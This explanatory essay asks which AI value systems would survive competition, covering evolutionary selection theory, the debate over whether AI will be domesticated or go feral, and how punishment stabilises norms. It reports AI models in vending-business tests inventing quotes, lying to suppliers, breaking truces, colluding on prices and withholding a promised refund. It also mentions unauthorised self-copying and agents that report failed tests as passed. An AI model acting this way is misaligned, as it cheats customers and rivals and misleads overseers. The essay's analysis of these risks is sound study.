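# Which AI value systems would survive competition, and would we endorse them?

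## What it would mean for an AI's values to survive

Companies build AI systems to do some things and refuse others. A customer-service assistant tries to settle complaints and won't hand over another customer's address. A coding agent tries to make a program pass its tests, and may or may not be willing to cheat on them. These aims and refusals differ between systems, and the systems compete for users, money, computing power and influence over what people decide. Businesses drop some systems and run thousands of copies of others, and developers build new systems on the ones that did well. If this goes on long enough, it could change which values AI systems hold without anyone choosing the change.

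People were asking which human values would survive competition, and whether we would approve of them, long before AI existed. Work on the same question about AI can therefore draw on evolutionary biology, game theory, anthropology and moral philosophy, and more recently on experiments with language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. Some writers expect competition to eliminate most of what people care about. Others reply that the people who care about these things are themselves a product of competition.

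### Value specifications

A value specification is whatever determines what an AI system aims at and refuses to do, whether that is its training, its written constitution or its instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training. The constitution includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons, and sets a high standard for honesty. Anthropic argues that Claude's position and influence make honesty "even more crucial" for Claude than for people (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

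Even so, two Claude models show how far specifications can differ. The firm Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 no longer used the deceptive tactics of earlier models, though it still joined some price cartels. It also did worse at the business. Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested later the same year, made up competitors' quotes while bargaining with suppliers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces with rival sellers, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar coordination anyway.

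Both models came from a company that had published a text in favour of honesty, and both had the same job of making money. So the text and the job can't fully specify a model's values. Much of the specification must lie in the training, where it is hard to read.

In an earlier test that TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, withheld it because "every dollar matters", and finished with $8,017, well ahead of Gemini 3 on $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 on $3,591. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* records that lying to suppliers returned in Claude Fable 5, which came between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The tests establish that both sorts of specification exist, but not how much of the gap in earnings comes from lying, because the models differ in much besides honesty. Opus 4.8, for example, also coped badly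 with other agents who set out to exploit it, which would cost a business money however honest its manager was.

### Persisting, spreading and dominating

Suppose one developer sells an assistant that refuses profitable deception, and a rival sells one that doesn't. Saying years later that the honest specification survived could mean that it persists in a niche, where customers such as hospitals and courts still pay for it while everyone else uses something else. It could mean that the specification is spreading, so that its share of all AI activity is growing. Or it could mean that it dominates, and most AI activity, or most of what AI systems control, runs under it.

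The number of copies alone can be misleading. If the honest assistant goes from 1,000 copies to 2,000 while its rival goes from 1,000 to 8,000, the honest assistant has doubled in number, but its share of the total has fallen from half to a fifth.

A group's values can spread without becoming dominant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees large families as a blessing. Many members leave, but the average Hutterite woman has nine children. The sect has kept growing without coming to dominate North America.

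People who seem to disagree about which AI values will survive sometimes mean different things by survival. One might say honest AI will survive because some customers will always want it, while another says it won't because ruthless systems will end up controlling most of the economy. Both could be right, since the first is talking about continuing to exist and the second about dominating. Domination can also end the competition, because the winner might fix its values in place for a very long time, which is known as lock-in.

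### What selection requires

Competition on its own doesn't guarantee that values will change in any particular direction. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
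3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

These conditions do not require genes or scarce resources. Lewontin points out that a population would evolve just as well through cultural inheritance. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use and one divides faster, selection is already occurring. One AI specification could likewise spread faster than another in a booming market where neither loses customers.

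The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that the third condition is too strict. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Evolution therefore requires parents to pass on the trait, but not their reproductive success. For AI, the relevant test is whether an honest system's successors are honest, regardless of how well they sell. The resemblance can also be loose, as long as offspring are more like their parents than like individuals picked at random.

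Godfrey-Smith also shows that counting offspring can miss selection altogether. In one example, every individual splits into exactly two, but type A splits every day and type B every second day. After ten days, a single A has become 1,024 and a single B has become 32. This matters for software because people copy and replace it at very uneven speeds.

If a company withdraws its deceptive models, the mix of models in use changes, but Godfrey-Smith would count that as only part of evolution by selection. Later models must also resemble the ones that remained. The theory applies whether a drought or a person with preferences does the removing, so developers and customers could select among models just as breeders select among animals.

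Selection is a process in which variants with different inherited traits last or multiply at different rates because of those traits. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it lasts or multiplies in a given environment, so it can change when the environment does. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA copy themselves in a test tube. With a chemical in the mixture that slowed copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Over 41 minutes, that puts the mutant ahead by a factor of more than a thousand. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

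### A dilemma in coins

For AI systems that trade and bargain, other AI systems are a large part of the environment. Game theorists use the public goods game to show what can go wrong in that situation. Four players each have 10 coins, and each either puts all 10 into a common pot or keeps them. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including any who put nothing in.

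| How many of the other three contribute | Coins you end with if you contribute | Coins you end with if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |

A player who keeps their coins ends up 5 coins better off, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, they each finish with 10 coins instead of the 20 they could have had. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice adds up to a worse result for everyone.

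An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no one would gain by being the only one to change. Everyone keeping their coins is an equilibrium, because a person who switched to contributing would end up with 5 coins instead of 10. It is not an equilibrium for everyone to contribute, because one person could switch to keeping and get 25 coins instead of 20.

If the contributors together take 6 coins from anyone who keeps, a lone keeper ends with 19 coins, one fewer than by contributing, so "everybody contributes" becomes an equilibrium. The example ignores the usual cost of fining people. The players now have a norm, a shared rule of behaviour that people or agents follow partly because others follow and enforce it. "Everybody keeps" is still an equilibrium too, because if nobody contributes, nobody collects the fine.

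Which strategy wins the coin game depends on whether individuals or groups are competing. Without the fine, keepers finish 10 coins ahead of contributors in any mixed group, but a group of four contributors holds 80 coins in total, while a group of four keepers holds 40. Lewontin noted in 1970 that the three conditions apply to populations as much as to individuals, but that there was almost no direct evidence of selection above the individual. Selection at two levels can also act in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, one abnormal particle multiplies at the expense of its normal counterpart inside the organism, but a mould with only the abnormal kind dies, so neither kind drives out the other.

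### Fitness and goodness

Nothing so far implies that what is fit is also good. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for this confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere froze again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. In the *Prolegomena* to *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley (1894) wrote that the survivors are the best adapted to current conditions and "in that respect, and only in that respect, the fittest". Moral feelings may well have evolved, but so did immoral ones, and a thief follows nature as faithfully as a philanthropist does. Huxley also made the much stronger claim that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what brings success in the struggle for existence, which is doubtful, as the example of the fined keeper shows.

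Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) describes Spiegelman's experiment, in which viral RNA was moved from dish to dish with everything it needed for copying. Over 74 generations it shrank from 4,500 bases to 220, losing whatever it no longer needed. Sotala fears that humans will likewise lose their attachments once technology makes them unnecessary. The experiment supports only part of this fear. The RNA could shrink because the laboratory supplied everything else it needed to be copied, so the analogy holds to the extent that a future economy would do the same for minds without friendship or curiosity.

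If we can't use fitness to judge which values are good, we need another standard, and here that is endorsement. To endorse values is to approve of them in a way that would survive full information and careful reflection. Endorsement is always by particular people, and they may disagree. The owner of a vending machine might, after long thought, endorse an agent that fixes prices, even though its customers would not.

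### From Huxley to AI

Huxley's lecture drew replies at once. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* agreed that nobody should learn right and wrong from how nature eliminates the unfit, but found Huxley's own ethical assumptions not fully intelligible. Five years later, John Dewey's *Evolution and Ethics* (1898) used the lecture to reopen the question of how the ethical process relates to the cosmic one. In the 2000s, Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" applied the problem to the future. Bostrom later cited the paper for the idea that minds running on computers could copy themselves until they were back at subsistence level. Sotala reports two of Bostrom's scenarios. In one, people hand over their thinking to outside programs piece by piece until no conscious experience remains. In the other, only drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic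 output measure" increases fitness. Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that could steer evolution, but Sotala doubted that it would work. Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) extended the worry to markets, governments and any other contest in which giving up something valuable brings an advantage. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* called this too pessimistic because the conclusion seems to require agents who are 100% selfish and may fail if they are only 95% selfish. More recently, Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, and Joe Carlsmith and Beren Millidge have asked what sort of values it would reward. By 2026, Andon Labs was publishing the earnings of models that lie alongside those of models that mostly do not.

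### The argument in three premises

Most of this debate fits into one short argument:

1. The values of AI systems will be under selection.
2. Selection will favour certain values over others.
3. Those values are ones we would endorse. (The pessimist's version: they are not.)

Selection might not act on AI values if developers wrote each specification from scratch, ignoring which earlier ones had succeeded, or if values were locked in early. Even strong selection might not favour any particular values. In the game with fines, a population of contributors and a population of keepers are both stable, so which one survives depends on where the players started.

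Optimists and pessimists can agree on the first two premises and still disagree about the last. The optimist expects competition to favor groups like the one with 80 coins, while the pessimist expects it to favor individuals like the keeper who ends up with 25. Evidence about what wins can show whose forecast is better. Whether to welcome the winner depends on whose endorsement counts and whether they would still approve of it once they knew how it had won.

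## Whether AI values are under selection, and who does the selecting

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would shape AI systems whatever their designers intended, because AI development already meets Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems differ in their goals and in how they plan. Developers make new systems by modifying or imitating old ones, so successors resemble their predecessors. And people copy some systems far more than others.

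Hendrycks then argued that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. Suppose one company instructs its agent never to break the law, and a competitor instructs its agent not to get caught breaking it. The competitor's agent can do everything the first one can, and can also take profitable opportunities that the first must pass up. Companies and governments trying to beat their rivals will adopt whichever agents work best, and Hendrycks expects those agents to "follow weak moral constraints". Cooperation in nature evolves mostly between relatives or between animals that can return a favour, but humans are not related to AI systems and may eventually have nothing to offer them.

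The claim that AI meets Lewontin's conditions is easy to accept because the conditions are undemanding. Meeting them isn't enough to suggest that AI will take over, since sheepdogs meet them too. It is harder to show that selection would make AI selfish.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute that step. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. This is selection by Lewontin's definition, and it has produced roughly the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition to show that AI is under selection, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody picks the winners. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between blind and deliberate selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and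 Friederich agree that selection occurs either way, but think the distinction is decisive for what selection produces.

Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each population in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. This framework can be used to describe how far AI development resembles evolution in the wild. AI has an unusual position on most of the dimensions.

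Selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Cells make at most about one error for every ten billion base pairs they copy. A computer can copy a model's files with no errors, so a million running copies of an assistant may start with identical values. The variation that selection needs must then come from somewhere else, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether it will come from accidental errors or from designers' deliberate changes.

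Organisms mostly change a little at a time, while developers can replace a whole design at once, and the new design may not inherit whatever made the old one successful. Developers also constantly borrow from each other, whereas animals inherit almost everything from their parents.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the foresight of whoever is selecting. Unlike a natural selection pressure such as drought, engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and they can reject a system because they dislike where it is heading.

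Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Here, domesticating an animal means controlling its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while fighting dogs are fully domesticated. So is a weapon that an army improves by keeping the deadliest versions. "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction," Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. The army might well endorse its weapon's values after careful reflection, but the people targeted by the weapon would not.

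### Choosing systems and changing them

People can steer AI values at two points: they decide which systems to copy, and they alter the copies. An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, separates the two effects. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version that amounts to this:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f* / *f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*)

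*z* is any trait, such as honesty, *f* is a system's fitness, *f̄* is the average fitness, and *z′* is the trait's expected value in that system's successors. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other part, which Harris calls the mutation term, measures how successors differ from their parents, weighting each parent by the number of successors it leaves.

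Suppose 50 of 100 agents are honest. Each honest agent leaves one successor, and each dishonest agent leaves three. The next generation has 50 honest agents out of 200, so selection has cut the honest share from 50% to 25%. If the developer then retrains a third of the dishonest successors to be honest, that adds 50 honest agents and brings the share back to 50%. The share is unchanged despite strong selection against honesty. If the developer stops retraining, the share falls to 25%, then 10%, then under 4% over the next three generations.

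This is why it matters whether developers keep correcting their models and can tell which ones need it. In Harris's own model for AI, people control only selection, by deciding how much computing power each system's descendants receive. The systems design those descendants themselves. Boudry and Friederich could point out that GPT-4 was not producing its own successor, but Harris starts from the observation that AI systems now play a substantial part in designing theirs.

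Selection in this model doesn't necessarily make systems fitter. If every program designs a worse successor, average fitness can fall to zero. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy that only reproduces itself. Developers do something similar when they keep old models and go back to them if a new one disappoints.

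Harris also considers what happens when people reward appearances. If a system's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success at seeming more useful than it is, selection will increase both. Choosing which systems to copy by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, would reduce the risk of rewarding false appearances.

Boudry and Friederich argue that stories about AI systems hiding selfish motives from the people selecting them assume what they are supposed to explain, because an AI that hides selfish motives must already be selfish. That works against stories about a scheming AI, but Harris's result doesn't require scheming. An agent that tends to report failed tests as passed will look better than it is, and people who trust the reports will make more copies of it. Boudry and Friederich also say that in a Darwinian story, deception would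 have to build up over many generations without designers pushing back effectively. In the example above, they would expect the retraining to prevent this.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) of "evolvable AI", whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder setting, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

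Tierra is a small-scale example of an ecosystem setting. Its digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and over many generations they have produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction, which closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI, but denies that current methods are anywhere near the ecosystem end. Müller and colleagues had offered the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign of movement in that direction. In this system, coding agents rewrite themselves and the program keeps the promising versions. Boudry replies that the program selects agents mainly by their scores on two sets of coding problems that humans chose.

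The two sides also disagree about whether selective breeding would make AI harder to control. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, which made neither harder to manage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that people will select AI for cognitive ability, which may be what lets a system escape their control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control than they used to be. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring ambition, but weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only make chess moves. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account can do a lot of damage even if it doesn't want power.

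Müller and colleagues object that domestication suggests a single breeder, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors all modify and copy AI systems. Boudry answers that domestication usually worked this way too. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and produced a great variety of breeds. If many people select AI for different purposes, it should be less likely that all of it turns out selfish.

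A developer may select for docility, and a platform may then select for engagement, or a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry says those people are still breeders, much as tobacco companies were when they made cigarettes more addictive. That seems right, but knowing that a human did the selecting does little to settle whether we would endorse the resulting values, since that human may want something most other people would reject.

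Boudry condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can judge only its "phenotype", the behaviour they observe, and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an assistant does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000, and its developer tests 10,000 conversations. The developer would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the assistant would do it about 10,000 times over a billion conversations with customers.

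Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is a risk but points out that it is an old one, since dog breeders selected on behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder who overlooks a dog's rare bad temper ends up with a bad dog and perhaps some bad puppies, while a developer who overlooks a similar flaw in an AI may release it to millions of people at once.

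Boudry also denies that current models are deceptive in the biological sense, arguing that a deployed model's spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is the weakest part of the reply, because some of the models that lied in Andon Labs' vending tests also made more money, and businesses may buy more of the models that earn more. Selection could then favour deception even if the model doesn't care about being copied, just as moths evolved false eyes on their wings without understanding them. Boudry's claim that developers train deception out of later releases is a better defence, though in the same tests lying reappeared in Claude Fable 5 after disappearing in Opus 4.8.

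Both sides agree that an ecosystem setting would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation in tests. They think such copying could lead to an ecosystem setting, but don't yet consider it a product of evolution. Once systems reproduced on their own, any imperfect attempt to remove them would favour the ones that were hardest to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI will likely go feral eventually, but expects a long contest that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Those systems would then do the selecting instead of humans, and would do it with foresight.

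AI systems can fall anywhere between the two settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators will struggle to apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Most AI today is much closer to the breeder end. Its values are under selection, mostly by people, who are often thinking about price or convenience rather than values.

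### Four levels of selection

Who does the selecting depends on what people are copying or dropping. A customer-service agent, for example, runs on a prompt that a shop wrote and a model that a developer trained, and the developer operates under a state's laws.

| Level | What carries over | What varies | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of the instructions | Aims, tone and prohibitions | Businesses and users who reuse or discard it |
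| Model | Trained parameters, data and training methods | Honesty, caution and other dispositions | The developer before release, customers afterwards |
| Developer | Staff, written policies and habits of training | How much profit it will give up for safety | Customers, investors, courts and regulators |
| State | Laws, buying rules and military doctrine | What it demands of AI or forbids | Voters, rival states, and success in trade or war |

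Prompts can change fastest, because anyone can rewrite one in a minute and copy it exactly. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents differed only in their prompts, selection could shift even a trait nobody was paying for.

Customers help select AI models because their choices affect which ones developers keep and build on. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) compares consumer choice with mate choice. Some women may prefer unfaithful men, and if their sons are unfaithful too, the women's genes can spread even though the men are bad for them. A preference can therefore persist without benefiting the person who has it. Similarly, customers who enjoy flattery could keep a flattering assistant on the market even though it gives them worse advice.

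Natural selection may act on AI companies even though they don't have offspring in the ordinary sense. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve without reproducing if its members' interactions with the environment change which kinds are common. If a cautious company grows from a tenth of the market to half of it, cautious AI becomes more common even though no company has reproduced. Boudry and Friederich count this kind of growth as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

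Boudry and Friederich use airlines to argue that selection among companies can favour safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures, which led to costly settlements. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. But they say customers, regulators and courts have to penalise danger for this to happen, and they admit that this is harder with AI. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. Plane crashes are also hard to hide, whereas a customer may never find out that an AI assistant lied.

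The case for selection among states is weaker. There are only about two hundred of them, they last a long time, and AI policy is one of many reasons why a state might prosper or lose a war, so luck will count for a lot. States do compete, and Hendrycks expects national rivalry to push governments towards the most effective agents. For now, though, states probably matter more as selectors of developers, because they can buy from one and ban another.

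Selection at one stage can undo selection at an earlier one. A developer may discard many manipulative versions of a model and release the honest one, but its business customers may then test many prompts and keep the one that makes the model most manipulative. Müller and colleagues describe selection as acting at several stages of a system's life, so that later selectors can bring back traits the developer had removed.

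### When developers copy each other

Selection can act between developers only if they differ. For example, suppose two companies are the same size, and Company A's assistants deal honestly with 90% of customers while Company B's do so with 50%. The average is 70%. If A then triples in size because customers prefer honesty, and B stays the same size, the average rises to 80%.

Now suppose that before any of this happened, the companies had borrowed heavily from each other, and A's figure had fallen to 80% while B's had risen to 60%. The average is still 70% at the start. When A triples, it rises only to 75%. If the companies had copied each other until both stood at 70%, the average wouldn't move at all, however fast A grew. (Population geneticists call the share of variation that lies between groups F_ST, and here copying drives it towards zero.)

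This is what Boudry and Friederich mean when they write that selection loses traction as lineages become tangled. They expect AI lineages to be especially tangled where companies publish their models for others to build on. Copying between lineages makes it matter less which lineage wins, but it can also spread a useful trait faster. Bacteria, for example, pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, which, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains, saves them from waiting for the right mutation. Similarly, if Company B had adopted A's training methods because A was doing well, the average would have gone from 70% to 90% without any customers switching.

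Companies copy some things more readily than others. A rival can read a published constitution or adopt a training method much more easily than it can acquire the judgement of the people who use them. Developers will also copy what they think made a competitor successful, which could be its honesty or its ability to keep people talking. If every developer copies the same sales trick from the market leader, customers who hate it can't switch to a company that doesn't use it, so their dislike no longer affects which company grows.

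## Why a norm can be stable whatever it requires

In the coin game, a fine of 6 coins made it an equilibrium for everyone to contribute. Contributing also helped the group, but the fine would have worked without that benefit. It could keep four people throwing 5 coins each into the sea, because anyone who refused would save 5 coins and lose 6. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, worked out a general version of this in a 1992 paper, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups".

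### The cost of breaking a useless rule

Suppose a group of 20 people has a rule that helps nobody, such as copying out every message by hand before sending it. A member who obeys loses 5 points a day. A member who disobeys loses 19, because each of the 19 others fines them 1 point. Everyone therefore obeys, and the group loses 100 points a day.

The purpose of the rule never enters the calculation. If the rule were instead to keep rubbish out of the village well, and obeying it also cost 5 points, the choice between losing 5 and losing 19 would be the same. The well would be much more valuable to the group than the copying, but a violator would get to drink from it too. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, show this algebraically. In their model, people who cooperate and people who don't both receive an equal share of the benefit, so it cancels out when one payoff is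 subtracted from the other. If nobody makes mistakes, the advantage of cooperating is

*N* × *p* × *ρ* − *C*

where *N* is the size of the group, *p* is the share of members who punish, *ρ* is the fine each of them imposes and *C* is the cost of cooperating.

What a rule requires still matters because it affects how many points people lose by obeying and whether others can see a violation. The group of 20 couldn't sustain a rule if obeying it meant losing more than 19 points. The useless rule would survive even if 13 of the 19 enforcers stopped fining people, because a violator would still lose 6 points to save 5. With five enforcers a violator would break even, and with four they would gain a point.

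In *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (2001), the economist Herbert Gintis combined biologists' and economists' models of how norms spread and similarly showed that a norm can be stable even if it makes both the individual and the group worse off.

### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

So far enforcers have lost nothing by imposing fines, but suppose they lose 0.2 points for each one. Whenever someone breaks the rule, a member who obeys it but leaves the fining to others ends up 0.2 points ahead of the enforcers. Such a person is called a second-order free rider. If people copy whoever is doing best, enforcers will gradually disappear, and once fewer than five are left, obedience will disappear too.

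*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two solutions that Boyd and Richerson tried. In the first model, punishment made free riders start cooperating. If punishers gained more from this than they lost by punishing, the population settled into a mixture of cooperators who punished, cooperators who didn't, and free riders. In the second model, punishers also punished anyone who failed to punish, and only in this model could "anything else" become stable. In the group of 20, a member who doesn't fine an offender saves 0.2 points but loses 18 if each of the other 18 bystanders fines them a point for it.

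The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already suggested this in 1986 and called it a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. The players in his computer model differed in how boldly they cheated and how readily they punished. *The evolution of metanorms* replicated and extended the model, and its results generally supported Axelrod's. However, running the model for longer or slightly changing some of its settings can reverse the outcome.

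Metanorms can also protect cheaters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Horiguchi and colleagues told language-model agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and agents punished others for punishing cheating, apparently because they saw the punishers as disrupting order.

A metanorm also needs enforcing, so somebody has to punish the people who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd thought this infinite series of punishers was a mathematical trick, not a description of how people behave. They proposed that a slight tendency to copy the majority could end the series.

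In their model people learn in two ways: they copy those who are doing well, and they copy whatever is common. If *p* is the share of people who follow a practice, then from one round to the next

change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *α*) × *D* + *α* × (2*p* − 1)]

*D* is how much the practice benefits those who follow it, scaled between −1 and 1. *α* is the weight people give to conformity. The conformity term is positive when more than half the group follows the practice and negative when less than half does, so it favors whatever the majority does.

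Conformity alone is unlikely to sustain cooperation that requires personal sacrifice. People would have to give conformity a weight of more than one half, and then no new practice could spread, however useful. Much weaker conformity can sustain punishment. Once nearly everyone cooperates, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers sacrifice very little. Punishing non-punishers requires even less sacrifice, because it is needed only when one person fails to cooperate and another fails to punish that person.

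Suppose members of the group of 20 make mistakes 1% of the time. Henrich and Boyd approximate the conformity needed to sustain the fining of violators as the error rate times the cost of fining divided by the size of the fine, or 0.002. Each further level of punishment multiplies this by the group's size times the error rate, which is 0.2, so it falls to 0.0004 for fining people who don't fine violators and 0.00008 for the level above. At some level, even a tiny amount of conformity is enough. Punishment at that level makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to following the original rule.

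The approximation assumes that the error rate is less than one divided by the group's size, so a round has less than one mistake on average. In a market of 1,000 AI agents that each err 1% of the time, there would be about ten mistakes a round, and enforcers would have to punish in almost every round.

Conformity can also make up for weak fines. If everyone punished but the fines totaled only 4 points, while obeying meant giving up 5, obedience would still be stable as long as conformity had a weight of more than one sixth. Henrich and Boyd suggest this might help explain why Americans wait in line, vote, and pay more tax than fear of punishment would seem to justify.

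None of this favours good norms over bad ones. A group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also at equilibrium, and conformity helps keep it there. Henrich and Boyd rely on competition between groups to explain why cooperation spread.

Krasnow and colleagues think that Boyd and Richerson gave up on their first model too soon. They doubt that real people punish non-punishers, and they argue that people punish free riders because it gets more work out of them. They simulated populations of up to 1,250 agents, in groups of 5 to 25, over 10,000 generations. The agents could evolve any probability of punishing. After being punished, a free rider cooperated whenever the punisher was present. Cooperation and punishment both evolved without competition between groups.

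If this is why people punish, "or anything else" is too strong, because an enforcer gains when a neighbour starts helping with the harvest but not when one starts copying messages by hand. Krasnow and colleagues' simulations show that useful norms can survive without metanorms, but they don't test whether useless ones would die out, because the agents couldn't punish cooperators.

### How accidents select a norm

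If many different norms can be stable, stability alone doesn't determine which one a group ends up with. It depends partly on history, since groups tend to keep the norms they have. But people also make mistakes and try things out, and occasionally enough of them do so at once to shift the group to a different norm.

Economists often illustrate this with a stag hunt. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 points each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 points whatever anyone else does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Suppose each hunter is paired at random with another member of a large group. If a share *x* of the others hunt stag, hunting stag earns 4*x* on average, which is more than 3 only when *x* is above three quarters. "Everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are both equilibria, and every hunter would prefer the first.

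Now suppose that each hunter has 20 possible partners, who each do the opposite of what they intended 10% of the time. If everyone has been hunting stag, six mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice, and the chance of at least six in one round is about 1 in 90. If everyone has been hunting hare, it takes 16 mistakes to make stag the better choice, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3 trillion. So over a long period the group will spend almost all its time hunting hare.

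Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) proved a general result of this kind in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. In their model, successful strategies spread through a finite population while random changes keep disturbing it. In symmetric games with two players, two strategies and two strict equilibria, the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose strategy does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. In the stag hunt, hare earns 3 against such a partner and stag earns 2. The economist Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year. He called a state stochastically stable if a population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

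Kandori and colleagues found that the better equilibrium is selected when both strategies have the same worst possible payoff. Suppose two companies' agents earn 4 points each if both use a good data format, 3 each if both use a poor one, and nothing if their formats don't match. The good format is the better choice once more than three sevenths of the others use it, so it takes fewer accidents to move a group to the good format than away from it. In the stag hunt, the worse convention wins because a lone stag hunter goes hungry, while a lone hare hunter eats as well as he would if everyone hunted hare. Dealing honestly among cheats is more like hunting stag than like choosing a data format.

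A useless rule can be risk-dominant too. Suppose each member of the group of 20 either obeys the copying rule and fines everyone who doesn't, or ignores it completely. As before, a member loses 5 points by obeying, 0.2 for each fine they impose and 1 for each fine they receive. If half the others follow the rule, a member loses 6.9 points on average by joining them and 9.5 by staying out. Following the rule becomes worthwhile once eight of the 19 others follow it by accident, while abandoning it becomes worthwhile only once 12 of them lapse by accident. Accidents would therefore tend to lead this group to follow the rule, even though the group loses 100 points a day by obeying it.

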